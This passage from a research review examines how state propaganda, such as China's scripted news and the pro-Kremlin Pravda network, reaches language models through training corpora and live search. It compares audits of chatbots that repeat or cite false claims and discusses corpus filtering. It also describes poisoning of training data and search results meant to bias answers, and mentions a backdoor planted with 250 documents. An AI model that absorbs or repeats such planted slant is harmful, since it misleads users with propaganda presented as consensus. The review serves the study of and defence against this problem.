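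These guarantees limit what an attacker can change, but they don't make the winning answer true. If most honest pages repeat a popular misconception, giving each page a separate vote protects the misconception from interference. Separate votes also don't make the sources independent, since ten copies of one press release would produce ten matching votes.

### What invented facts cannot show about live search

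Testing with invented facts isolates the effect of a source's name, but it makes the test less like a real search, where the model has usually been trained on text about the subject and the competing claims are rarely equally plausible. The model's prior answer may even come from the same pages that the search returns, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

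Schuster and colleagues also measured the probability of a single answer letter, without written reasoning. A search assistant that reasons and runs further searches might trace several reports to one press release, or it might find more copies and become more confident. The experiment does not show which is more likely, and it cannot show how often search results contain a false majority. Audits of live chatbots test the whole system, but a wrong answer alone does not show whether the search, the model's training or its weighing of the documents caused the error.

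## Propaganda in training data and in chatbot answers

A government that controls newspapers can have the same article printed in many of them, so a reader who compares the papers will find that they agree. China's central government does this with articles it scripts. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 530,694 such articles, some of which had appeared in commercial newspapers.

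The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, produces similar agreement without controlling any newspapers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers on sites that look independent. Ordinary syndication also puts one author's text on many pages, but it usually credits the news agency, so a careful reader can discount the copies.

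These copies can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. Copies in the training corpus change the model's parameters, and their influence may last until the developer trains a new model. Copies that a search program finds while the chatbot is answering are only in the prompt, and the developer can block the site the next day.

Studies of propaganda also measure different things. A chatbot may repeat a false claim as true, cite a propaganda site while debunking it, or describe a government in flattering terms without saying anything false.

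### Scripted news in training corpora

Waight and colleagues carried out six studies of the training route. In the first, they compared 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages, with the scripted articles and with 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted two documents as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other or both had copied a third.

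About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia found a twelfth as many matches. A matching document, such as an official report on a party congress, may still be accurate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the scripted language had spread to other sites, where a reader could not tell from the address who had written it.

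Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized such text. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases in training. The test doesn't measure how much state text their corpora contained, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize.

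### How scripted news changes a model's answers

The first two studies show that the text is present, but not that it affects answers. The third study tested for an effect by training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on additional Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary web pages.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy, while the version trained on web pages called it an autocratic state.

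This result is causal, because the versions differed only in the text they were trained on. But the effect in commercial models could be much smaller. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and the scripted news came last in its training, when text tends to have more influence on the parameters.

In the fourth study, researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each had come from. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53%, close to chance, on questions about other subjects. With language models as judges, the figures for four commercial models ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users'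 questions.

These two studies varied the language of the prompt, so they show that the language changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably than people who write in English, even without government influence.

The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government and institutions more favourably in that language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable. This result is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many other ways.

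Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for the results of all six. Their argument is fairly convincing for China, where they have evidence for each step, but for the other countries they have only the correlation.

The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers repeated three of the studies with newer models for their companion website. All the new models still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and they completed the state media phrases much more often than the older models had. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

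This kind of slant is a shared error, so taking more samples in the same language will not reveal it. Asking in a second language is a better check, because a clear difference between the answers shows that at least one is slanted. Agreement between languages is less informative, because the same slant can appear in both. In the third study, scripted Chinese news also shifted answers in Japanese, Korean and, to some extent, English. A developer could also make the answers match by translating every question into English, which would hide the difference without removing the influence.

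### State media in different languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media articles in two large web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages by searching for the web addresses of known state outlets. About half are repeats of the same article from different crawls, which they kept because training corpora contain them too.

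State media in this sense includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a high share is not always a sign of propaganda. The last column of the table multiplies the other two to give the share of all pages that come from outlets under government control:

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
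| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

In Russian and Chinese, which have far more text from other sources, state media made up only 1.0% and 0.2% of the pages. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but only 12% of their matches were on known government or news sites, which is about 0.2% of their corpus. The studies used different corpora and lists of outlets, so the two 0.2% figures may agree by coincidence. Still, a count based on web addresses will miss most copies of state media text.

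State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share of these pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under an older classification of the outlets. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when many independent outlets stopped allowing web crawlers to copy their pages. A corpus can therefore become more one-sided even if governments publish no more than before.

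### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, searched the archive for pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. It held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

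To check whether archived propaganda ends up in models, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. They could not test most of the Pravda material this way, because it is newer than the model's training data. Their results for older propaganda were mixed:

- **An RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine.** RT is a Russian state outlet. Common Crawl had archived this article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
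- **Reliable Russian News.** The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from this site, which belongs to another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the text the researchers tried.
- **Glassbridge.** This network of Chinese public relations firms builds pages that load their text with a script. The crawler does not run scripts, so the pages that the researchers checked were empty in the archive. The model did reproduce press releases from the network that did not need a script.

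DFRLab goes too far in concluding that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. The second case shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no detectable trace, and a model that can continue an article may still reject its claims when asked about them. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that experiment planted a harmless backdoor, not a false belief.

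### Searching state media for answers

Li and colleagues also tested how state media could affect answers through search, using 720 questions about which country disputed territories such as Crimea belong to. They gave four models passages from state media and compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. The state media passages made the answers match Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 tests and more often in 2. Passages from Wikipedia made them match more often in 7 of 8 tests, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the standard.

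For each question, the researchers used either media from only the country associated with the question's language or pooled media from all the countries that claimed the territory. With pooled media, the models' answers agreed more across languages but matched Wikipedia, the reference, least. Some of the questions may have no neutral answer, and the models dated from 2024.

### Two audits from spring 2025

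NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known audit of the Pravda network's influence in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 34% of 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real response in 18%. The headlines gave 33% instead of 34%.

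A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found a much lower figure, with only 5% of 416 answers supporting a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Another 7% or so cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim.

**Prompts.** NewsGuard wrote an innocent prompt, a leading prompt and a malign prompt for each story. The malign prompt imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. Malign prompts produced 150 of the 450 answers, so they could in principle account for nearly all of the roughly 151 false ones. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that malign prompts were more likely to produce falsehoods, but that innocent and leading ones also did. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?"

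NewsGuard tested more chatbots and more stories than Alyukov and colleagues, who used 13 questions. Five of those questions were adapted from NewsGuard's report, and these five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 of the false answers Alyukov and colleagues found had come from these five questions, the error rate would have been only 13%. So unless NewsGuard's other ten stories were much harder, the choice of stories cannot explain the gap in error rates. The wording, the choice of chatbots or the scoring must have mattered too.

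Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that mentioned a claim while flagging it as disinformation, and criticize it for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules. Without these, readers cannot tell how much each difference between the studies contributed to the gap in their results.

We should count citations of Pravda sites separately from false answers. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, four used the links to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, while the rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini never cited Pravda, but it gave about two thirds of all the false answers.

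Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to *data voids*, subjects with little reliable coverage. The chatbots cited Pravda only in answers to NewsGuard's questions and to five very specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and never in answers to three widely discussed questions. The researchers would have expected citations on broader questions too if the network had influenced chatbots in general.

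This is good evidence that the lack of other sources matters, but it does not rule out manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could look for such gaps and fill them. They think the Pravda network does not do this, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material on any subject. Their citation evidence is about live search, so it is weak evidence of what the models learned in training.

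### Audits from 2026

The think tank Demos tested five models in three languages on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. One was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. The test produced 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), reports that 17% of answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the group as a legitimate voice. Another 31% discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions on the source, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that the model tested was retired and had been available only to developers.

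The highest figure comes from Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers. But Claude also flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those answers, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

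*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the largest audit, found much less propaganda. Its system generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the share was lower for questions from the news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

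| Audit | Basis of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, with a third of the prompts malign | 450 | 34% repeated the falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% supported the falsehood |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one fake organisation | 3,000 | 17% served the propaganda |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% repeated the claim, and 20% to 34% presented it as true |
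| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

These figures do not show a trend over time, because the audits asked different questions and counted different things. The last row is probably the best guide for ordinary questions about the war, while the fourth row is more relevant for questions about obscure claims that appear only on pro-Kremlin sites.

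Reporters Without Borders found that most of the chatbots it tested gave users content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions (The Insider, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, 2026). The study did not test whether the chatbots presented the outlets' claims as true.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims. GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site in about 15% of chats, compared with 3.5% for Perplexity, but it also cited three times as many sources per chat. In chats about the war in Ukraine, 3.0% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility in its ordinary mode and 0.8% in its thinking mode, so longer reasoning may help a model choose credible sources.

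### What the audits imply about agreement

Most of these audits report the share of false answers across all questions. We can't judge from that share whether voting would help, because a majority vote removes false answers that a model gives occasionally to many questions but keeps those it gives consistently to a few.

Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions eight times for each chatbot. Two answers from the same chatbot to the same question differed on whether they supported the claim in 3% to 4% of cases for three of the chatbots, and in 17% for Gemini. About 13.5% of Gemini's answers were false. If the false answers had been spread evenly over all the questions, two answers would have differed about 23% of the time. If Gemini had been consistently wrong on a few questions and right on the others, they would never have differed. The measured 17% is closer to the first case, so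 asking Gemini again after a false answer would often have produced a conflicting one. However, this estimate rests on only 14 false answers.

Comparing chatbots may be a weaker check. Alyukov and colleagues saw several chatbots support the same false claims when asked the same questions. We would expect this if their search programs found the same few pages.

The Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers said it had, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and others said there was no evidence. Here too, the disagreement was a useful sign that something was wrong.

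One of Claude's answers to the same question was more useful than a vote. Claude said that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry and that it could not find independent confirmation, so in effect it counted the reports as one source. In the experiments with invented facts, by contrast, a second copy of the same table strongly influenced the models.

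### Filtering as a response

A developer can exclude known propaganda sites from a chatbot's live search. The Global Disinformation Index tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, the search results for 30 of 34 answers included these sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar in the two conditions (10 and 13). Other pages may have carried the same claims, though the test was too small to rule out an effect from excluding the sites.

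Filtering training data is harder to reverse. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed blacklisted sites, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. It still found a lot of propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it used a program to sort that text into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

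They filtered only the Russian text by topic because Russian law punishes people who publicly oppose the war or contradict the state's position on LGBT rights. Agreement among Russian websites on these subjects is therefore partly a result of censorship. This is a good reason to discount it, since a model would otherwise learn it as ordinary consensus. The researchers also cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's falsehoods in about a third of answers, but this is weaker support given the later audits.

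The second step can catch copies on sites that are not on any blacklist, which matters because most of the scripted Chinese text was on such sites. But it selects documents by topic rather than accuracy, so it probably also removed independent Russian journalism and accurate history. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural detail, for example from forum discussions. They lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter and have not tested the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows how much propaganda the filter kept out of its answers.
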